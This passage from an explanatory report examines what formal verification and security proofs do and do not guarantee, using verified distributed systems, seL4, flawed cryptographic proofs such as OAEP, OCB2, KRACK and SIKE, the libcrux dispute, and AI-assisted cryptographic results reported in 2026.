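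One of Verdi's faults is harder to attribute to unverified code. A server that has been offline asks the leading server for the requests it missed, and a function generated from verified code builds the list by calling itself once for each request. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory set aside for them, and the leader crashed. The recovering server could then crash the others one after another. The proof showed that the list was correct but did not cover how much memory the function needed to build it.

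### What seL4 assumes about hardware and time

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware behaves correctly, including any device that writes directly to memory, such as some network cards. If a faulty card overwrites the kernel's data, the kernel can malfunction even though its code is correct.

CompCert's testers found that a formal model of hardware can also be incomplete. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a number, but CompCert's model of the processor left out this limit, so the compiler produced instructions containing numbers that were too large. The mistake did no harm because the assembler, which turns these instructions into binary, rejected them.

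Time is a larger omission in seL4's case. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design, that the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorisation. The proof does not cover leaks through timing. Suppose a program with a secret key shares a cache, a small and fast memory, with a spy program. The key determines which parts of the cache the first program uses, and using them pushes out some of the spy's data. The spy then times its own reads, and the slow ones show which parts the other program used. This reveals something about the key, but the theorem is still true because the model does not include the time a read takes.

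A proof that the kernel returns the right result also doesn't show that it does so by a deadline. Proofcraft announced in June that it had verified seL4's MCS configuration for RISC-V, an open processor design. This configuration lets designers limit how much processor time each program gets. The proof covers whether the kernel follows its rules for sharing time, but engineers still need to measure or calculate how long its operations take on a particular chip.

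### Weak specifications and faulty tools

IronFleet's servers recognise duplicate requests and carry out each request only once. Without this protection, a customer whose payment request arrived twice might pay twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require it. The developers confirmed the finding but did not consider it a fault. In their view, the consistency property they had proved did not include this protection, and the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

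The team built a tool that automatically disables parts of a program to see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification is too weak. The method requires no formal definition of what users want, but someone has to decide which explanation is right.

Chapar's specification fault was simpler. A test program was supposed to check that any user who saw the message "Uploaded" could also see the new photo. It checked the message a second time instead of the photo, so the check could never fail. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges a specification error in a verified cryptographic library too.

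The other three faults were in the tools around IronFleet's verifier. These tools are much less prominent than a proof assistant's kernel, but two of the faults could let incorrect programs pass, as a soundness bug would. The third prevented verification from running.

### Proofs about compiled programs

Developers can remove the compiler from the trusted computing base by proving properties of the machine code. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) reports that seL4's developers have done this for RISC-V. AI has since made such proofs possible for far more software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

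The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. Each test runs part of a library on an input and checks whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic's project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq proofs. A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

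EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Fuzzing cannot come near this coverage. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs, and Gopinathan's 105.8 million runs could have covered at most about 2.5% of them. Fuzzers choose their inputs cleverly, so they find more than this figure suggests, but OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing of these libraries had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Nobody can prove that a program never crashes while it still has a bug that crashes it,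 so some of these proofs must apply to repaired code. Users of older versions do not have the same guarantee.

Because the specifications were converted automatically from fuzz tests, the people who wrote the tests in effect chose what to prove. They were trying to find crashes and had no reason to define correct behaviour. A decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing could satisfy such a specification, much as the sorting program that returned an empty list satisfied its own. The specifications also do not cover functions that no test calls. A reviewer therefore has to read the original tests and the program that converted them.

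Google DeepMind used a different approach for the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote specifications under human guidance, and other agents that had to prove the approved specifications. The resulting 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which is a lot to review but only one line for every 250 lines of proof.

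A proof about RISC-V code does not apply to the same library compiled for x86, the design used in most PCs, because the compiler produces different instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely deployed. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have proved how a complete x86 program behaves as a Linux process, and they believe theirs is the first published proof of this kind.

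These proofs still depend on models of the processor and of Linux. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers the remaining trusted part huge and wants people to name the properties proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". For the 123 libraries, the claim would be that particular test programs do not crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, which is still much stronger than any claim fuzzing could support.

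### Comparing verified and unverified software

The Csmith experiment comes closest to a fair comparison, because every compiler was tested on programs from the same generator. Csmith found wrong translations in each of the commercial compilers within a few hours. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which it could not find any. CompCert had some advantages, however, because it accepted only part of the C language and Csmith was designed mainly to test the optimisation stages, where CompCert's proofs apply. Regehr, one of the testers, later pointed out that confidence in CompCert also requires checking that its formal models of C and of x86 processors are right.

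Fonseca and colleagues compared their results with known bugs in mature, unverified distributed systems. Those systems had many protocol faults, but the team found none in the verified prototypes. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that a proper comparison would give different techniques the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. None of these studies did that. A team that spent years on testing instead of proof might also have removed most protocol faults.

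Where testers found faults also depends partly on where they looked. Fonseca's team excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so their results are not evidence that those parts are reliable. But they searched the protocols thoroughly, which makes the contrast between the protocols and the shim layer convincing. Based on that contrast, they built a toolkit that tests the connections between proved code and everything else instead of the proved code itself, and it detects 13 of their 16 faults.

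None of the studies measured how often verified software fails in service, and a count of faults isn't enough to work that out, because the failure rate also depends on how the software is used. For example, Verdi's leader crashes when another server is more than 500,000 requests behind. A server would fall that far behind after a little over eight minutes offline in a service that handles 1,000 requests a second, but after almost six days in one that handles one request a second.

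## Case histories in cryptography: systems that were proved secure and then failed

Cryptographers have published security proofs since the 1980s, mostly on paper, and attackers have had good reason to look for what the proofs missed. Several systems failed because they used unproved code alongside proved code, as in the bug hunts. Others failed because the proof contained a mistake, the model left out something an attacker could do, or a problem that cryptographers thought was hard turned out to be easy.

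### How a security reduction works

Nobody knows how to prove outright that the encryption people use online is unbreakable, so cryptographers prove that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. This proof is called a security reduction, and it has four parts.

1. **The scheme.** This is an exact description of how to make keys, encrypt and decrypt. In the simplest form of RSA, a public-key scheme from the 1970s, the sender encrypts a number x by raising it to a public power e and keeping the remainder after dividing by a public number N.
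2. **The attacker model.** This sets out what attackers can do and what counts as success. In a common version, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to guess which. The attacker may also ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext, which is known as a chosen-ciphertext attack.
3. **The hard problem.** For RSA, it is to recover x from the remainder without the secret key.
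4. **The bound.** This is a formula that limits the attacker's chance of success, beyond lucky guessing, in terms of the chance of solving the hard problem with similar effort.

The proof describes a program that would solve the hard problem by running a successful attacker as a subroutine. The program hides the problem in the ciphertext it gives the attacker, answers the attacker's requests as the real system would, and works out the solution from what the attacker does. If nobody can solve the problem, no such attacker exists.

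Often the program has to guess. If the attacker makes q requests and only one of them gives the solution away, a program that picks one at random is right with probability 1/q. The bound is then:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ q × P(hard problem solved)

Suppose q is 2⁶⁰ and the chance of solving the problem is 2⁻¹²⁸. The proof then guarantees only that an attacker's chance of success is at most 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸, or about 1 in 300 quintillion. This is still tiny, but the guarantee is about a quintillion times weaker than the "128-bit security" a buyer may have read about. If the attacker needs to break only one of a billion (about 2³⁰) keys, the bound rises to 2⁻³⁸, or about 1 in 275 billion. To restore a guarantee of 2⁻¹²⁸ for a single key, the designers would need a problem that attackers solve with probability at most 2⁻¹⁸⁸, which means longer keys and slower encryption.

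The scheme may still be exactly as strong as the hard problem, because a loose bound like this greatly weakens what the proof establishes without providing an attack.

### Two arguments with mistakes in them

In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP, which mixes a message with random data before a function such as RSA encrypts the result. Cryptographers believed that Bellare and Rogaway's proof covered chosen-ciphertext attacks, and standards bodies adopted the scheme. In 2001, Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* showed that the proof had a gap.

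The program in a reduction has to answer decryption requests without the secret key. OAEP hides the message with G(r), the output of a hash function G on a random value r. The proof assumed that nobody could produce a valid ciphertext without computing G(r), so the program could keep a list of the attacker's calls to G and use it to recover the message. Shoup noticed that an attacker might turn the ciphertext it had received into another one with the same r without learning r, in which case the list would contain nothing useful. He constructed an artificial setting in which the attacker can flip chosen bits of the hidden message, ask for the decryption of the altered ciphertext, and flip the bits back to get the original message. No standard reduction could therefore prove OAEP secure for every function of the kind that Bellare and Rogaway had allowed.

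RSA turned out to be safe from this problem. A comment in OpenSSL's source code, in a copy hosted by the European standards body ETSI, refers to Shoup's proof for RSA with small exponents and to a newer proof by Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern. But *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* (Boldyreva, 2009) points out that the newer proof's reduction is loose, so the security it guarantees is not very high for the key sizes people use. The reduction runs the attacker twice and needs both runs to succeed, so its chance of solving RSA is roughly the square of the attack's chance. Even if nobody could solve RSA with probability above 2⁻¹²⁸, the proof would not rule out an attack that succeeds with probability of about 2⁻⁶⁴.

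OCB2 failed much more seriously. It encrypts long messages with a block cipher, which scrambles one fixed-size block at a time, and adds a tag that exposes tampering. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became one of six such methods in an ISO standard (Minematsu, 2018, *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*). Inoue and Minematsu then forged messages after seeing a single encrypted message whose contents they mostly knew (2018, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*).

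OCB2 combines each input to the cipher with a secret mask that changes from block to block. It also masks the output, except for the final block. The proof relied on an earlier theorem about this masking, which holds only if nobody uses the same mask both with and without masking the output. A sender never does this, but an attacker can use a two-block message to make a one-block forgery, so the recipient uses the first block's mask as the mask for a final block.

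The attack takes only a few lines. Write E for the cipher, ⊕ for adding bits without carrying, and L for a secret value from which OCB2 makes the masks 2L, 4L and 6L. The sender encrypts the first block M₁ as

C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁).

For a one-block message, OCB2 instead adds the block to a pad P = E(2L ⊕ len), where len is a public constant that encodes the block's length. If the attacker can get the sender to encrypt a message with M₁ = len, then C₁ = 2L ⊕ P. The attacker now sends the recipient the single block C₁ ⊕ len. The recipient removes the pad and gets 2L ⊕ len, and expects the tag

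E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len) = E(4L ⊕ len).

This is the pad the sender used on the second block of the original message. The attacker knows that block before and after encryption, so they can get the correct tag by adding the two versions together.

At first the attacks affected only authenticity. Bertram Poettering then found a way to distinguish OCB2's output from random data, and Iwata built on both results to recover messages (*Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, 2018). *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combines the work of all four researchers. Changing the key length or the block cipher would not have helped, because the attack does not target the cipher.

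### A missing event and an easy problem

WPA2 protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins one, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof about this exchange in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described an attack called KRACK in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

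When the phone receives the third message, it replies and then installs the key. If the reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again, and the phone installs the same key again. Each installation also resets the packet counter, which gives each packet a nonce, a number the phone should never use twice with the same key. An attacker can force this reset by blocking the reply.

WPA2 encrypts a packet by adding it to a stream of bits computed from the key and the nonce. If two packets m₁ and m₂ use the same stream s, adding their encrypted versions cancels it:

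(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anyone who knows or can guess one packet can then read the other.

The 2005 theorem remains true. It established that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to, and KRACK violates neither property. The model did not include key installation, so the proof could not rule out a device installing the same key twice. In 2020, with that omission known, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger added key installation and nonces to a machine-checked model in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* and proved that the repaired protocol resists such attacks.

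SIKE failed because its security proof relied on a false assumption. SIKE was a key-exchange scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition in July 2022. Its secret was a map between two elliptic curves, and its public key revealed where the map sends certain points. The proof assumed that finding the map was hard even with this extra information. At the end of July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which used the points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret key for SIKE's smallest proposed parameters in about an hour on a single processor core.

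Researchers had studied the problem underlying SIKE for 11 years before finding that it was easy. The reduction was still valid, because it showed only that SIKE is secure if the problem is hard, but it was no longer useful. Smaller advances on a hard problem can also weaken a scheme, as happened in 2026 with the AI-assisted attack on the signature scheme HAWK.

### The dispute over libcrux

Developers of newer cryptographic libraries prove that their code computes what a standard prescribes. This is a claim about the code's correctness, not about the security of the standard's mathematics. One such library is Cryspen's libcrux. Before the dispute, *Fast, constant-time, correct* (Bernstein, 2025) quoted Cryspen's advertising, which described formal verification as giving the highest assurance that libcrux was "safe to use and free of bugs".

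In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that the same input to libcrux gave different keys and signatures on two computers. A fallback routine for processors without a particular instruction passed the wrong values. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) used this fault to open a series of posts criticising Cryspen, which it calls "CE Labs". Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software collected the findings in *Verification Theatre* (2026), which by June listed thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. One had caused decryption failures in Signal.

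Another fault, in hpke-rs, allowed nonces to be reused, as in KRACK. The library counted messages with a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Its check for this never triggered because it compared the counter with a limit that a 32-bit number cannot reach. Few applications send that many messages under one key, but in any that did, an attacker might have been able to read or forge messages.

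Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) describes a fault in the code that verifies signatures made with ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. The verifier must reject a signature if any number in it is too large. For one set of parameters, every number must be below 130,994, but a doubled constant raised the limit to 262,066. The format cannot represent anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature. Symbolic Software warns that attackers could exploit this to split a network, with some computers accepting a signature that others reject. The post does not demonstrate a forgery, and the wrongly accepted values were at most 78 above the proper limit.

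The other four findings are more relevant to the value of proof because they were in the specifications and proofs themselves. ML-KEM, in the table, is the matching US standard for key exchange.

| Where the error was | What the developers wrote | What they should have written |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM specification, decompression | Add 1,664 before dividing | Add half the divisor, to round correctly |
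| ML-KEM specification, encryption | Add polynomials in two different representations | Convert one of them first |
| Lemma about reading ML-KEM data | Each value fits in 1 bit | Each value fits in 12 bits |
| ML-DSA specification, multiplication | x times x | x times y |

In February, Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He said that libcrux was a pre-release library with verified and unverified parts, that its documentation listed which parts were verified, and that nobody had found a bug "in the verified code". He accepted blame for the faulty fallback routine, which he had written. Symbolic Software answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which described the three ML-KEM errors.

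Symbolic Software itself reports that the running ML-KEM code rounds and converts correctly, and that the multiplication error cannot affect deployed software. Nobody showed that a verified part of the program produced a wrong result. But the company's status page listed the module with the 1-bit lemma as proved correct, while the default settings made the proof tool accept that module's proofs without checking them. Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification of all the code before the team merges it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that enabled the checks for this module. If that search was complete, Bhargavan's description was wrong for at least this module.

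The critic also overstates some findings. *We Found Bugs* claims that the wrong rounding formula disagrees with the standard on every input for five settings of the divisor. With the largest of those divisors, 2,048, the formulas differ on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both turn 0 into 0. *Even More Bugs* concludes that the multiplication error makes the affected proofs worthless. But by the paper's own account, the prover had no access to the wrong definition and used separate axioms that describe ordinary multiplication. Those axioms were unproved and contradicted the definition. This is a serious weakness, but it does not imply that any conclusion drawn from them was false.

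Both parties also have commercial interests, since Cryspen sells verified software and Symbolic Software later released a library that competes with hpke-rs. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen closed its four proposed fixes, blocked its account and then applied the fixes without credit. However, RustSec (2026), a public database of flaws in Rust software, credits Kobeissi with first reporting one of the faults, and Symbolic Software notes that Cryspen credited the discoverer when it repaired the ML-DSA faults in March. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects and begun examining hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for the prover.

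### Secrets that leak through time

A correct program can still leak a secret through timing, as with the shared cache in the seL4 example. Suppose a program checks a 16-byte authentication tag one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can time the check precisely can find each byte separately, with at most 256 guesses per byte, or 4,096 in all. Guessing the whole tag at once could take 2¹²⁸ attempts.

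Programmers prevent timing attacks with constant-time code, which does the same work whatever the secret is. In July 2026, RustSec reported that compilers sometimes produced machine code that was not constant-time from the tag check in libcrux's version of AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, although the check was meant to be constant-time. In the worst case, attackers could have forged messages. No proof failed, and the advisory notes that the developers had never guaranteed constant-time machine code. The component's description, reproduced on Rust Digger's *libcrux-aesgcm* (2025), labels it "pre-verification".

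Where libcrux does have timing checks, they examine the source code. According to slides from the OpenSSL Conference, the checks forbid dividing secret numbers, comparing them, branching on them, or using them to choose a position in memory. The slides include the caveat that compilers can still introduce leaks. Bernstein gives the example of a 2021 change to the gcc compiler that often broke constant-time code by replacing a piece of arithmetic with a true-or-false value. He also mentions a 2024 demonstration that extracted keys from the reference version of Kyber, the scheme on which ML-KEM is based.

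The source-level checks have nevertheless found a real leak. Division takes longer for some numbers than for others, and most implementations of Kyber divided numbers that depended on secrets. Libcrux's developers found the fault, now called KyberSlash, while verifying their own code. Cloudflare had avoided a faster version of Kyber for fear of mistakes. Bernstein points out that the faster version contained no divisions, so it was immune.

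To rule out leaks that a compiler introduces, a proof has to cover the machine code. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an ML-KEM implementation that is proved correct and protected against timing attacks, and that runs as fast as unverified code. In November 2026, Verified Garbage, an experimental library written by AI models, extended this approach to every algorithm in a popular Python library on six processor designs. People review its specifications and leave the code and proofs to a proof checker. Even these proofs depend on processor makers' lists of which instructions always take the same time. ARM began publishing such a list only in 2020 and Intel only in 2022, and ARM later changed its list.

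Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal also cover machine code, but VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that they leave out key generation and side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and similar physical effects. An attacker could therefore read a user's messages through a timing attack or by predicting keys, even if all the theorems are true.

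### Which failures a proof checker would have caught

| Case | What went wrong | Would a formal proof have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| OAEP | A step did not follow | Yes |
| OCB2 | The proof used a theorem outside its conditions | Yes |
| KRACK | The model left out key installation | No |
| SIKE | The hard problem was easy | No |
| libcrux, specifications and lemma | Developers had not finished or run the proofs | Yes, once they did |
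| libcrux, other code | There was no proof | Only if someone extended the proofs to it |
| Timing leaks | The proofs did not cover the machine code's timing | Only with a model of that timing |

The OCB2 theorem was false, so no sound checker could have accepted a proof of it. Anyone writing a formal proof of OAEP's security would have got stuck at the step that Shoup questioned. In 2011 Gilles Barthe and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof of OAEP in *Beyond Provable Security*, using a stronger assumption about the underlying function.

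The libcrux specifications are a less obvious success for formal proof. The code was correct but the specification was wrong, and the developers had told the tool to skip the proof that the two matched. A complete attempt at that proof would have failed and led someone to investigate.

AI has greatly reduced the work this kind of checking takes. zkSecurity's *Lean4 formalization of "A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI"* describes how its author formalised the security proof of FRI, a component of systems that let one computer prove to another that it did a calculation correctly. The work took about six weeks part-time with two AI systems and revealed no serious flaw. The author also proved that the verifier accepts honest proofs, because a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the security theorem. One result from another paper remained unproved. Formalisation also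 does not protect against false conjectures. In 2025 mathematicians disproved the proximity gaps conjecture, on which some related systems had relied for their efficiency.

Machine-checked models can also be tested against known flaws. When DeepMind's researchers ran their system on earlier versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, it identified the flaws and could not complete the proofs, according to a report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. This is reassuring about the specifications, but the test covered only attacks that people already knew about. A test against WPA2's known flaws before 2017 would not have included key reinstallation.

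### The quarrel over "provable security"

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that presenting security as theorems and proofs is often of limited relevance to cryptography and often produces confusing and misleading papers. They objected to the phrase "provable security" because outsiders take it for a guarantee. They cited OAEP, where seven years passed before anyone publicly pointed out the gap in its proof. They also criticised authors who ignore how loose their reductions are when recommending key sizes. They did not reject all such arguments, and found some consistent with common sense.

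Oded Goldreich responded to an earlier version in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He wrote that it felt "ridiculous" to have to answer such a claim, and accused the pair of philosophical errors and misconceptions about theoretical research. Ivan Damgård's *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007) was more conciliatory and argued that theorists and practitioners both overlook what security proofs mean in practice.

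Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell give a better defence in their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*. A proof is always relative to a definition of security and an assumption, so anyone who wants to break a scheme with a valid proof has to attack one of those two, and reviewers know where to look. This fits KRACK, which got around the definition, and the attack on SIKE, which refuted the assumption. It does not cover OAEP and OCB2, whose proofs were not valid, and on those Koblitz and Menezes had the stronger case in 2007. Machine checking has since weakened their case, because reviewers no longer have to notice every bad step themselves. Their complaint about misleading names still stands, and so does their complaint about loose bounds, since a proof assistant would accept the bound of 2⁻⁶⁸ as readily as one of 2⁻¹²⁸.

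Neither side can settle the argument by counting cases like these. Cryptographers remember OCB2 because it failed, but nobody has a reason to write a paper about a scheme whose proof has held for 20 years. There is also no agreed list of proved schemes from which to calculate a failure rate. Four failures would be a rate of 10% among 40 schemes, but 0.1% among 4,000. Finding out whether proofs help would also require the failure rate of similar schemes without proofs, under similar scrutiny.

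The figures for verified code are only slightly better. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use, the developers of HACL*, an older verified library in Firefox and Linux, twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found faults in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. The library generates about 135,000 lines in all. By Bernstein's account, OpenSSL has had hundreds of listed vulnerabilities since 2016, but it does far more than HACL* and attracts more attackers. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. This comparison cannot give a failure rate either, because it covers only two projects and one was chosen because it had failed.

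## AI-found results and decisions about deployed encryption in 2026

A sceptic can test a claimed attack on a cipher by encrypting some messages with a random key. If the attacker's program returns the key, the attack works, even if nobody understands how. No such test exists for the claim that a cipher has no practical attack. The evidence for that claim is that past attempts to find one have failed, and a single new idea could still produce one. In 2026, AI systems produced results about encryption faster than cryptographers could absorb them, and the people who run encrypted systems had to decide what to do in the meantime.

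### HAWK, an attack that anyone could run

HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a NIST competition and survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK that one researcher developed with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview.

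HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker sees two descriptions of the same grid and has to find the transformation that turns one into the other. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow an attack, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Mythos found one, although one of its agents had rejected the idea as infeasible before a second made it work. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

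For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a hypothetical billion steps per second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Recovering larger keys remains infeasible, and the designers could have restored the intended security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and released working code with its paper in July. The security site PostQuantum.com reported in September that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the paper was published.

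Because the attack came with working code, the designers and NIST did not have to take Anthropic's word for it. A second result in the same post shows how much harder the decision might have been without such code. AES-128, a widely used cipher, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Mythos found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack. The attacker must first obtain the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run the attack, and the only support for the improvement is a written argument. Mythos took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

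Attacks for quantum computers also cannot be run yet, because no existing machine is large enough. In August someone claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is connected to lattice cryptography, and cryptographers had to check the claim by reading it. The hosts of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever recall in *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026) that the claim alarmed everyone for about a week, and they later added that it appeared to be wrong.

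### A theorem that stops short of encryption

The same podcast episode discusses a theorem on the defenders' side. The closest vector problem is to find the point of a given lattice that is nearest to a given point in space. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. An easier version accepts any lattice point that is at most, say, ten times as far away as the nearest one. On 1 August OpenAI published an AI-written proof that the problem stays NP-hard when this factor is n^(1/400), where n is the number of dimensions. Within days, other people using AI models had raised the factor almost to √n.

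Chris Peikert, a specialist in lattice cryptography, finds the proof elegant and original, and it slightly increases his confidence in lattices. But encryption relies on lattice problems with approximation factors of about n to n², and he thinks the problem in the theorem is very unlikely to be NP-hard at factors of √n or above. Encryption also uses different lattice problems from the one in the theorem. So the theorem, though correct and encouraging, does not establish that any deployed scheme is secure.

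### The lattice papers of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which it had produced with unreleased Claude models. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, and the other three increase confidence in unstructured lattices.

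A structured lattice follows an algebraic pattern, so a computer can store it compactly and calculate with it quickly. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and signatures, use structured lattices. Unstructured lattices are slower to work with but may give an attacker less to exploit.

Anthropic's algorithm is faster than earlier attacks only in the limit, as the lattice's structured pieces become very large. If n measures the size of each piece and the number of pieces is fixed, the running time is n^O(log n). The O hides a constant, and the theorem is true whatever that constant is. Write the time as n^(c log₂ n), where c stands for the hidden constant. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so the time is

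256^(8c) = 2^(64c).

The attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps if c were 1, which a wealthy attacker with a large enough quantum computer might manage, but 2¹⁰²⁴ steps if c were 16, which nobody will ever manage. These values of c and the older attack in the table, which takes 2^(n/2) steps, are only illustrations.

| Size n | Older attack | New attack if c = 1 | New attack if c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁶⁴ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
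| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁶⁹ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

With c = 16, the new attack overtakes the old one only between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192, where both are infeasible. A proof assistant could confirm the theorem about the limit, but the result would apply to n = 256 only if the formal statement included the constant. Auditors look for this kind of specification gap in formal statements, though here everyone could see it.

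In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, concluded that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That puts c well above 15 in the simplified formula. The group used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need, so its estimate also relies partly on AI, but its conclusion would hold even if the estimate contained a very large error.

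The standards have some further protection because they reach higher security levels by using more pieces while n stays at 256, and the exponent in the full formula also grows with the number of pieces. Ryan (2026) makes a similar point in the Trail of Bits post *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* about FN-DSA, a related signature scheme whose degree of 512 or 1,024 is also far too small for the attack.

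CIRG expects improved attacks soon but considers it an open question whether they will make the standards easier to break. The group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time needed to solve some hard problems. Otto reports that Anthropic became somewhat less confident that the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA will hold up in the long run, but still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

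Anthropic also told the reviewers that it had found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked, because a search can miss a real weakness, as the March search of Lean's kernel apparently did. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they spent on each.

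### The review group's advice

Otto (2026) reported the review group's launch on 29 November in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, a day after *The Guardian* described rumours of major findings at AI companies. The group's 21 members come from universities, research institutes and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and serve in a personal capacity. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, announced the group but said it was independent of the company. At launch, the website gave no details of how the group would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

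A day later it published its assessment, with advice for people who could not judge the papers themselves. It advised them to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer operations than the new attack needs. It also advised them to choose the highest security level that each application can support.

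The group also encourages hybrids. A hybrid key exchange runs two schemes and combines their secrets into one key, so an eavesdropper has to break both. This helps most when the two schemes rely on different mathematics, because a single discovery could break both if they used structured lattices.

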